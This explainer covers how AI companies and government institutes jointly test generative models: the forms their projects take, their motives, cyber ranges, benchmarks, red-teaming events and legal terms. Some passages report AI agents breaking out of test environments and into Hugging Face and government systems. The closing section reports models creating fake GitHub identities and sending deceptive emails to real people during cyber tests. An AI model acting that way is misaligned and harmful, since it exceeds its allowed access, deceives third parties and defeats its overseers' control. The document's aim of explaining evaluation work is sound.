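# Joint testing of generative AI by companies and governments

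## What joint evaluation is and why companies and governments do it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or actions on a computer in response to a request. An evaluator (whoever designs or runs the test) finds out what a model does by giving it a set of tasks under controlled conditions, recording the output and scoring it by a rule chosen beforehand. In a joint evaluation, at least one company and at least one public body contribute models, data, money, tools or staff. The best-known examples are the tests that US and UK government institutes run on new models from developers (the companies that build the models) such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, which happens before the public can use the model. Joint evaluation also includes exercises that several countries' institutes run together, and tests of products that a bank or a hospital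 has built on someone else's model.

Nearly all joint testing in the US and the UK is voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its American counterpart, CAISI (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), is the Commerce Department's model-testing centre and is part of NIST, the US measurement and standards agency. It also works through voluntary agreements (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*). Motives therefore matter more than they do in a compulsory vehicle inspection, because a test goes ahead only if both sides expect to get something from it.

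### Four things a test can measure

The question of whether a model is "safe" is too broad to test, so evaluators ask narrower questions about capability, behaviour, safeguards and finished applications. People who confuse these questions can draw wrong conclusions from correct results.

A model's capability is what it can do with enough elicitation, which means trying better prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. A high score is usually better evidence than a low one, because a failure may mean either that the model can't do the task or that the evaluator gave up too early. Refusals cause the same problem, since a model that declines to write attack code may still be able to write it. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore like to work with a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals reduced or removed.

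Behaviour is what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it. Capability is roughly the most a model can do, while behaviour is a matter of how often it does something, so measuring behaviour takes many ordinary-looking situations instead of one hard task. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed recent incidents in which AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. These incidents are relevant to both capability and behaviour, since the agents were able to do these things and did them.

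Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving harmful help. Evaluators test them by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make the system fail. Almost any safeguard gives way eventually, so it is more useful to measure how much skill and time an attacker would need than whether the safeguard can be broken. An evaluator who knows how the filters work can search for weaknesses much faster than an outsider. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this purpose.

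A hospital's or bank's AI assistant combines a model with instructions, documents, connections to other software and a particular group of users, so it can fail even when the model passes every test. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, knows most about those surroundings. Singapore's AI safety institute has written guidance on testing whole systems, which the AI Security Institute summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance recommends realistic test environments, representative data, and measures that capture both the result and how the system reached it. In Singapore's assurance pilot, outside testers tested finished applications of this kind.

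### Why neither side can answer alone

AISI tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack by having it try to break into cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range imitating a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in.

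On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

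This is a capability result and a strong one. It doesn't settle the original question, because AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and people who use the public product meet those safeguards. To get from "the model can break into Zero Energy" to "the model makes attacks on real organisations more likely", one needs at least two more pieces:

- how hard it is for an attacker to get the same help out of the public version;
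- how closely the range resembles the networks that real attackers go after, and what those attackers already manage without the model.

The developer holds most of what the first piece requires. It knows how its filters and monitoring work, and it can see what customers ask for. When a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are private, only the developer can produce a version with the safeguards off. NIST notes in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

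Governments hold most of the second piece. Security agencies know which groups are attacking whom, and with what methods, and they keep much of this secret. Staff need clearance to see it, and sometimes the test itself has to run in a classified environment. The US brings this knowledge into testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which draws experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks has to be collaborative because the expertise is "uniquely held" by these institutes and the agencies around them. That claim is hard to dispute for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though a company announcing a partnership has reasons to flatter its partner.

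Companies and governments can each do some of this testing alone. A company can hire former intelligence officers and build its own ranges. A government can test a model without any agreement when the weights are public. CAISI, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for anyone to download. The case for working jointly is strongest for private models before release and for threats where the relevant knowledge is secret. It is much weaker for tests of, say, general knowledge or translation quality, where the main gain is probably shared cost and comparable results.

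Even if a company and a government agree on every measurement, somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government answerable to Parliament. A public body can also address people who are not the developer's customers. Constantin reported that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. OpenAI could have published the same advice, but a water company would have had less reason to act on it.

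### What each side hopes to gain

The parties' stated aims overlap most on finding flaws. AISI says it works with developers to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Finding a flaw in a safeguard serves both purposes, because officials learn about it and engineers fix it. Microsoft says that it will use what it learns to improve the design of its products, and that rigorous testing builds trust in them. It is also working with NIST on shared datasets and procedures, which should make tests easier to repeat.

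Governments now put national security first among their aims, and it covers more than preventing harm. According to NIST, the purposes of CAISI's agreements include giving the government a clear view of what AI can do and of "the state of international AI competition". A developer that submits a model therefore also gives its government evidence of how far ahead or behind the country is.

The commercial aims get less attention. The UK government wants people to trust AI so that they adopt it and the economy grows. It also hopes to build an industry of testing firms, which it estimates could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right interventions, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Developers benefit if many markets accept the same set of tests. CAISI's mandate also requires it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"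 and help secure US "dominance" of international standards. This is in tension with its membership of an international body whose members promise to develop common practices together.

In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. This could happen even if no one involved objected to testing itself, because the US government wanted to review the models first, the developers had more to lose from offending Washington than London, and AISI had no legal power to require access.

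Companies and governments can also disagree about what to do with the results. A developer that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, while an institute that has found something worrying may want a delay. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public and company assessments differ. This lack of guarantees is probably the biggest weakness of joint evaluation, and better measurement would not fix it.

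### Who takes part

The public institutes are mostly small technical bodies inside a ministry or standards agency. They are distinct from the security agencies that supply knowledge about threats. AISI, for instance, is part of the UK's technology department and is not a regulator. It works with the NCSC, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and, on crime, the Home Office.

Specialist testing firms, such as Apollo Research in the UK, also take part, along with non-profits and universities, and they often do a large part of the technical work. When Australia contributed to an international exercise on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, it drew on a national research agency's data science arm, a university institute and three specialist organisations: Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs (Australian Government, *Improving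 international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Some non-profits make testing tools instead of running tests for a client. MLCommons, for example, produces AILuminate, a family of safety and security benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and is extending it to more languages with institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is an association through which leading developers work out shared methods.

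Outside evaluators have been gaining more access to AI companies. By September 2026, key developers had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). As the title suggests, access alone achieves only so much.

### From 2023 to late 2026

At the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the US announced one of the same name within NIST. In November 2024, the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US as first chair. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set four priorities: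 research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the US government also hoped the network would help avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". By then, the US, UK and Singapore institutes had led a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

Over the course of 2025 the word "safety" disappeared from all three names.

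The UK moved first. On 14 February 2025 it turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, added a team on criminal misuse and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Accounts differ on how much changed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said that it had concentrated on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the move a significant departure from the original mandate. Both accounts can be roughly right, since the institute kept testing for weapons and hacking risks while covering a narrower range of other subjects. A company is therefore better off working with the institute to test cyber capability than to test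 whether a recruitment tool discriminates.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read this as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found the commerce secretary's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised national security standards that would not limit innovators. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government for testing, with instructions to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

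The second American renaming barely changed the center's tasks. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump gave AI the official name "Super Intelligence" at the end of September 2026. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's current description gives, almost word for word, the tasks that SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

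The centre's leadership did change in 2026. One director lasted only days in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the connection to the White House was an informal reporting arrangement, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both accounts describe closer ties to the White House but differ on the form they took. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

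In December 2025, the International Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The Network's output since then fits that description. By the time members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished their first best-practice guidance, written mainly for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and eliciting capability.

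In Britain, the debate has meanwhile shifted from names to legal powers. On 12 October 2026, after the dispute over access, the Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was again evaluating the newest models, following work with developers and the US government. Five weeks later, the Commons committee listed the lack of any statutory right to model access as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

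## Choosing the form of the project

Most existing joint testing projects between companies and public bodies take one of four forms: an agreement between one company and one institute, a large research consortium, a non-profit that maintains shared tests, or a public event where many people try to make models fail. These differ in who decides, who may join, who pays and what the partners share. A developer may give one institute access to an unreleased model, but it is very unlikely to give the same access to a consortium of 280 organisations. However, two parties alone can't write a standard that the rest of the industry will accept.

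The best starting point is probably the decision that the result should inform. An official who has two weeks to judge whether a new model helps hackers needs access to that model and a few skilled testers. A standards agency that wants hospitals and banks to describe their tests in the same way needs many participants and can wait a year. Organizers can easily make the mistake of choosing partners before asking what they can do together.

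### Agreements between one developer and one institute

In August 2024 the US institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

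CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. The arrangement had therefore survived a change of president and priorities. This is an advantage of the form, since two parties can rewrite a memorandum much faster than a large group can renegotiate its charter.

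By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had still not released. Other forms of project seem unlikely to give a government that kind of access. But outsiders can't tell from the count how thorough each test was, or how often a developer changed a model because of one.

The developer and the institute make all the decisions, and other companies have no say. The developer chooses which models to submit and whether to act on the institute's findings (NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements"). The institute chooses its tests and can bring in experts from other agencies. Each side normally covers its own costs, so the institute's budget limits how much it can test. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its UK counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).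 With five large developers to cover, CAISI probably has to choose between testing many models lightly and a few in depth.

The partner can be an evaluator instead of a developer. CAISI makes agreements with both, and in October 2026 one of its evaluator partners, the data and testing company Scale AI, published a benchmark called DualChem. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An agreement with a developer lets the institute examine that developer's models, while one with an evaluator can produce a test that agencies may use on models from any developer.

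The UK's agreements cover more ground. AISI has tested Google DeepMind's models since November 2023, and in December 2025 the company signed a memorandum with the UK's technology department, DSIT. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe a move from testing to wider research, in which the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas and the partners publish joint reports. The topics are:

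- ways to monitor a model's written reasoning;
- the effects of AI on users' wellbeing, including cases where the model follows instructions correctly;
- the economic impact of AI, which the researchers will explore by simulating real work tasks.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives AISI priority technical access to the company's most advanced models for 36 months. It also goes beyond testing, covering a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of Google's Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and early access to scientific tools for British researchers. The memorandum creates no financial commitments, and taking part neither helps nor harms Google in later competitions for government contracts. That clause addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but officials may still hesitate to criticise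 a company whose software they hope to see in schools.

Partners can tailor this form to each government's interests, as Microsoft's two agreements show. With CAISI, Microsoft is working on better methods for adversarial testing, which means probing a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it. With AISI, it is studying high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how conversational systems deal with users in sensitive contexts. However, this tailoring may make results hard to compare across agreements.

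If every developer accepted the same testing procedure, the government could compare their models while keeping the details of each one confidential. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Because the government can only invite developers to take part, the comparison might lack the model that officials most want to see.

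There is good evidence that bilateral testing finds flaws. AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The main weakness of this form is that it depends on a few relationships. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before they were shared with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but AISI had no say in either decision.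 A consortium can carry on when one member leaves, whereas an institute that loses one of its few partners may lose access to one of the world's most capable models.

### A consortium with hundreds of members

NIST leads the largest consortium in this field. It announced the group in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and work began in January 2024. The consortium started with about 200 members and grew to about 280. The membership is very mixed, and NIST's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and Apollo Research as well as Boeing, Baylor College of Medicine, the Bank Policy Institute and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. State and local governments also belong, according to MeriTalk.

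Any organisation can apply to join NIST's AI Consortium if it is a legal entity and can contribute expertise, products, data or models. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, foreign organisations may join but individuals may not. NIST screens the applicants and, according to its May 2026 call for members, selects from those with complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. This rule is easy to run but does nothing to balance the membership, since software vendors could fill the early places if they applied before any patients' group.

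NIST also sets the agenda. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, a standard American contract under which a federal laboratory can provide a partner with staff and equipment but not money. Members therefore pay for their own work, which is easier for Amazon than for a small non-profit.

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and reorganised it into six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", which are draft standards that NIST makes as complete as it can before private standards bodies take over. Another produces templates for documenting datasets, models and tests, and a third identifies gaps in the science of evaluation. A group on annotation is developing tools for NIST's programme to assess AI's risks and impacts. Another will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on problems such as leaked information and faulty reasoning, so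 that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. The last group, on chemical and biological security, predates the reorganisation and is now restarting. Its members share what they learn about measuring chemical and biological risks.

The NIST consortium works mostly on how to test. The public statement that NIST allows members to make about it includes the words NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". NIST grades models in another programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, using data that only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

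It is difficult to say how much the consortium has achieved. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is a little too strong, since NIST does mention a first in-person meeting at the University of Maryland in December 2024, where members reviewed their work and planned the next steps. But this is little public evidence of progress for a group of 280 organisations. In July 2026 NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" the following month, which suggests that they had largely stopped. The membership rules probably won't make progress easier to follow, because members are allowed to say little in public beyond NIST's approved wording.

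A consortium can still be worthwhile. Its draft standards and shared templates can influence thousands of later tests, and a standard is more likely to be accepted if the firms that must use it helped to write it. But it is a mistake to join or found a consortium to learn whether a particular model is dangerous. The sign of this mistake is that after a year the members have working groups, a glossary and perhaps some useful guidance, but have not tested a single model. Adding members won't help, since each new one makes it harder for a developer to share anything confidential with the group.

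### Non-profits that maintain shared tests

A benchmark needs an owner to write the questions, keep some of them secret, replace those that have become too easy, and treat every developer alike. A government institute can do this for a few subjects, but a company can hardly do it for its competitors' products. This is the main argument for giving the job to a non-profit.

MLCommons grew out of a project that compares how fast different computer hardware runs AI. Its members include chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities. They fund it largely through membership fees, and their staff design the benchmarks together in working groups. Public bodies take part as partners and don't have a controlling vote. In December 2024 MLCommons released the first version of AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. It works as follows:

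1. The test uses about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm.
2. MLCommons makes half of the prompts available for practice. The other half is a held-out test set, which it keeps secret so that developers can't train their models on it.
3. Other AI models judge each answer against written rules about what counts as a violation.
4. The system gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". The middle grades depend on how its share of unsafe answers compares with that of a set of reference models.

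AILuminate grades systems by comparing them with reference models, so a "good" grade means that a system is roughly as safe as those models. It does little to show whether that level is safe enough for a given use. A buyer can use the grade to narrow down a list of suppliers, but a hospital would still need to know whether the model's medical advice is correct, which AILuminate was not built to measure.

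An obvious objection to this form is that companies pay for and help design the test that will grade their own products. The secret prompts make it harder to cheat on the finished benchmark, but members can still argue for hazard categories in which their models do well. Competition probably limits this, since other members will usually object to a category that favors one company, but all of them may prefer an easy test. A public partner is most useful here if it can add subjects that no member has a commercial reason to propose. MLCommons' work with Asian institutions, for example, covers languages and cultures that an English-language benchmark misses.

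Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gives the government a much stronger position. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, set it up in June 2023 as a non-profit subsidiary and decides its direction together with a small group of "premier" members. At the launch these were Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singaporean AI company Aicadium. More than 60 general members could use and contribute to the Foundation's open-source testing tools, but had less influence over its plans. The Foundation also runs projects with IMDA, such as Singapore's assurance pilot for finished applications.

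The two organisations suit different sponsors. Because no government owns MLCommons, it can more easily present a test as neutral between countries. The AI Verify Foundation can respond more directly to what Singapore needs, and its link to a government agency may help it bring companies and testers together. But a foundation of this kind depends on one government's continued interest, while a membership body like MLCommons depends on companies continuing to pay their fees.

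Working groups and non-profits are both slow compared with a bilateral agreement. A working group may need many months to agree on what counts as an unsafe answer, and it can't use secret intelligence about attackers. The effort is worthwhile when many people need the same measurement repeatedly. If twenty public agencies each wrote their own test of harmful answers, they would spend twenty times as much, and nobody could compare their scores. A non-profit has failed if developers report steadily better scores while deployers keep seeing the same problems with their users.

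### Public red-teaming events

All the forms so far rely on specialists, whereas a public event brings in people who use models in ways that specialists might not think of. The best-known one took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community group, organised it with partners including the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The White House supported the event and had announced in May that leading developers would take part.

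Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from a list of challenges, such as getting a model to state a false fact or reveal a hidden credit card number. The screen didn't show which company had made the model. Judges awarded points for successful attempts. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with eight models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

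Participants found many failures, some of which took no technical skill. One student persuaded a model that 9 plus 10 equals 21, which suggested that a user could talk a model into an error just by insisting on it. That would be serious if a worried patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis.

The format also has limits. Participants averaged about eight short conversations each, which may be enough to find a strange answer but not to discover whether a model can help an expert build a weapon. The results don't provide a reliable failure rate either, because participants were trying to make the models fail, chose their own challenges, and differed greatly in skill. If people broke one model twice as often as another, the reason could be the model or the people who tested it.

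Singapore's challenge in November 2024 was much smaller and more focused. IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together over 50 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries, according to the digital ministry's release *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (MDDI, 2025). The participants tested four models (Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION) for cultural stereotypes in languages other than English and compared the answers with those in English.

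The challenge drew on participants' judgement about their own cultures. They could recognise an insult that a developer in California might miss, and ask the question that leads to it, which a general benchmark won't include. With roughly six people per country, the challenge was too small to measure how common a stereotype is in, say, Vietnamese answers. According to MDDI, the data would go into benchmarks and automated tests for safety concerns in the region.

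The organisers of a joint testing event choose the models, the questions and the participants. They also pay most of the costs, while companies provide access to their models and many participants give their time. An event is therefore easier to start than a consortium, but nobody has to do anything afterwards. If it is poorly planned, it produces press coverage and a long list of failures, but no developer has to fix them and no test checks whether they come back in the next version. Before the event, the organisers should at least agree with each developer who will receive the findings and when the developer will respond.

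### Matching the form to the purpose

The table sets out which form fits which purpose, and how partners can tell that they have chosen badly.

| What the partners need | Form that fits | Who decides and who pays | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings about an unreleased model or a secret threat | Agreement between one developer and one institute | The two parties decide; each covers its own costs | Nobody can compare results between developers, or testing stops when one party withdraws |
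| Common terms, methods and draft standards | Research consortium | A public agency leads; members pay for their own work | The group publishes guidance but tests nothing |
| Comparable scores for many models over several years | Non-profit with a maintained benchmark | Members and sometimes a public owner decide; fees or public money pay for it | Grades rise while users keep meeting the same failures |
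| Unexpected failures, and the views of people outside the field | Public red-teaming event | The organisers decide; sponsors and companies contribute | A long list of failures that nobody has promised to fix |

Suppose a health ministry and three model suppliers want to test a clinical chatbot. Patients would describe their symptoms, and the chatbot would tell them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The ministry has to decide whether clinics may use it and which of the three models it should run on.

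A consortium of hospitals, suppliers and universities would let everyone with an interest join, and it would be the right choice if the ministry wanted all hospitals to document their tests in the same way. But it would probably spend its first months settling membership and definitions while the clinics waited for an answer. A general safety benchmark is faster. The ministry could use one to exclude a model that gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions, but a good score would not show that the chatbot recognises a heart attack.

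The ministry's question is about particular products, and the suppliers will want to keep their technical details from each other. Bilateral agreements therefore fit best, but the ministry should depart from the usual practice by using the same terms and test plan for all three suppliers. If it negotiated each agreement separately, one supplier might exclude questions about children and another might insist on choosing the software settings, and the ministry couldn't compare the results. A single evaluator, perhaps a university hospital, should run all the tests on each supplier's complete chatbot. The ministry should keep the test cases secret.

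The ministry also has to decide how many cases it needs. Suppose doctors write 500 cases in which the patient needs urgent care. The chatbot misses 10 of them (2%) with model A and 20 (4%) with model B. This difference could be due to chance. If the evaluator treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.04 × 0.96/500), or about 1.1 percentage points. The difference of 2 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. With 2,000 cases and the same error rates, it would be about 3.7 standard errors, which would be convincing. Because all the models answer the same cases, the evaluator can also compare them case by case, so somewhat fewer than 2,000 would probably be enough.

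Good cases take time to write, however. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to write and check each one, 1,500 extra cases take 500 hours. To use that time well, the ministry could hold a small red-teaming event before the doctors write most of the cases, inviting 40 nurses, patients and interpreters for a day to find situations that the chatbot misunderstands. They might discover that it overlooks a local expression for chest pain, or that it becomes less cautious when a patient says that an ambulance would be too expensive. The doctors can then write cases on these points, and the formal test will measure how often each model fails on them.

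The suppliers will release new models within months, so the ministry will need to repeat the test. If health ministries in other countries want to use the test too, a non-profit could take over the test cases, keep some of them secret and split the cost of new ones among the users. Starting with the non-profit would have meant waiting for several countries to agree on what good triage looks like. After a first round of testing, they could base that discussion on a working test and its results.

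## Agreeing the legal terms

Once the partners have chosen a form for their project, they have to write down what each of them may do and what they must keep secret. Developers and institutes mostly use a memorandum of understanding, which usually isn't legally binding. A US federal laboratory can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), as NIST does for its consortium. Congress has fixed many of the terms of a CRADA. Both kinds of agreement require the developer's consent, so a government that wants to test a model without it needs a law, such as the European Union's AI Act.

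### Scope and binding force

The US institute's 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI cover each company's major new models. The partners could disagree about what counts as "major", since a company might consider an update too small to submit even though it makes the model much better at hacking. They can avoid this by agreeing on a trigger for testing that both can check, such as a new version beating its predecessor by a set margin on a particular cyber test.

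Companies and governments should also decide how their agreement treats models that a company uses internally and may never release. Many earlier governance proposals overlooked these models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agreement that covered only the weeks before a public launch would probably have missed that model.

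The scope clause also limits the evaluator. An institute that receives a model to test its hacking ability should not pass it on to a trade ministry that wants to learn about the company's next product.

If Google DeepMind stopped sharing models a year into its 36-month memorandum with the UK, AISI could complain but probably couldn't sue. This lack of enforceability may be acceptable for access, because a reluctant developer could comply with a binding contract and still give the testers very little help. It is less acceptable for leaks, which do immediate and often permanent harm. A sensible compromise is a non-binding memorandum on access with a binding confidentiality agreement attached.

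### Trade secrets and ownership

CRADAs rest on the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, which Congress amended in 1986 to let federal laboratories work with companies in this way. Under the statute, the rights to an invention depend on whose employees made it:

- If only the company's employees made it, the company may keep it. The government normally gets a free and irrevocable licence to use it for research and other government purposes.
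- If a laboratory employee made it or helped to make it, the laboratory can license or assign its rights to the company. The company must have the option of an exclusive licence for a field of use agreed in advance, and the government again keeps a free licence.

These rules suit a new sensor better than an AI evaluation, which mostly produces test questions, logs, scores and methods for getting past safeguards. Few of these are worth patenting, so the partners need separate clauses to cover them. Copyright won't always help. Works that US federal employees write as part of their job have no copyright in the United States, so CAISI can control a test its staff wrote only by keeping it secret. If the developer's engineers wrote the test, the developer owns the copyright and could stop the institute from using the test on a competitor's model.

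The simplest division of rights is probably that the evaluator owns the tests, the developer owns the model and all information about how it works, and both may use the results. The agreement needs a separate clause on who may publish them. The developer should also promise not to train on the test questions or the logs of the test. Otherwise the next model may score higher only because it has seen the questions.

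The CRADA statute is more helpful on secrecy. A laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information obtained from its partner. For up to five years, it may also protect information that it produces under the agreement, if that information would have counted as a trade secret had it come from the company. Suppose CAISI tests a model under a CRADA and discovers in January 2027 that a certain phrasing gets past the model's filters. If the finding meets that condition, CAISI could withhold it until January 2032, when hardly anyone will be using the model. Five years may be too short for a finding about how to make a pathogen, so officials would have to protect that finding in some other way, such as by classifying it.

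Developers also have to consider how well the government will protect the information it collects. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. An agreement should therefore specify who may see the material, where they may store it, and how quickly they must report a breach.

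### Freedom-of-information requests

A public body can't promise to keep everything secret, because citizens and journalists have a legal right to ask for its records. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that business information counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause can serve as that assurance, so the wording of the agreement is important. Information that a laboratory develops under a CRADA can be exempt for the five years mentioned above.

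Outside a CRADA, the legal terms can be less clear. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would share software vulnerabilities. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order leaves open whether FOIA would apply to what companies submit, and whether the government could use those submissions in enforcement actions against them. A company might reasonably hesitate to report its own vulnerabilities while these questions are unsettled.

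In the UK, AISI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act's exemption for commercial interests depends on a public interest test, so officials may have to release information that would embarrass a developer. An agreement can't override the Act, but it can require AISI to tell the developer about a request and hear its objections before replying.

Even a successful request for records may reveal little. Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested records about the government's framework for testing AI models and went to court over the request. The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described them as only "very partly" revealing. Partners who want the public to trust their project would do better to publish the agreement themselves and black out the few passages that need protection.

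### Damage during testing

Events in July 2026 showed why a clause on damage matters. During AISI's cyber tests that month, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

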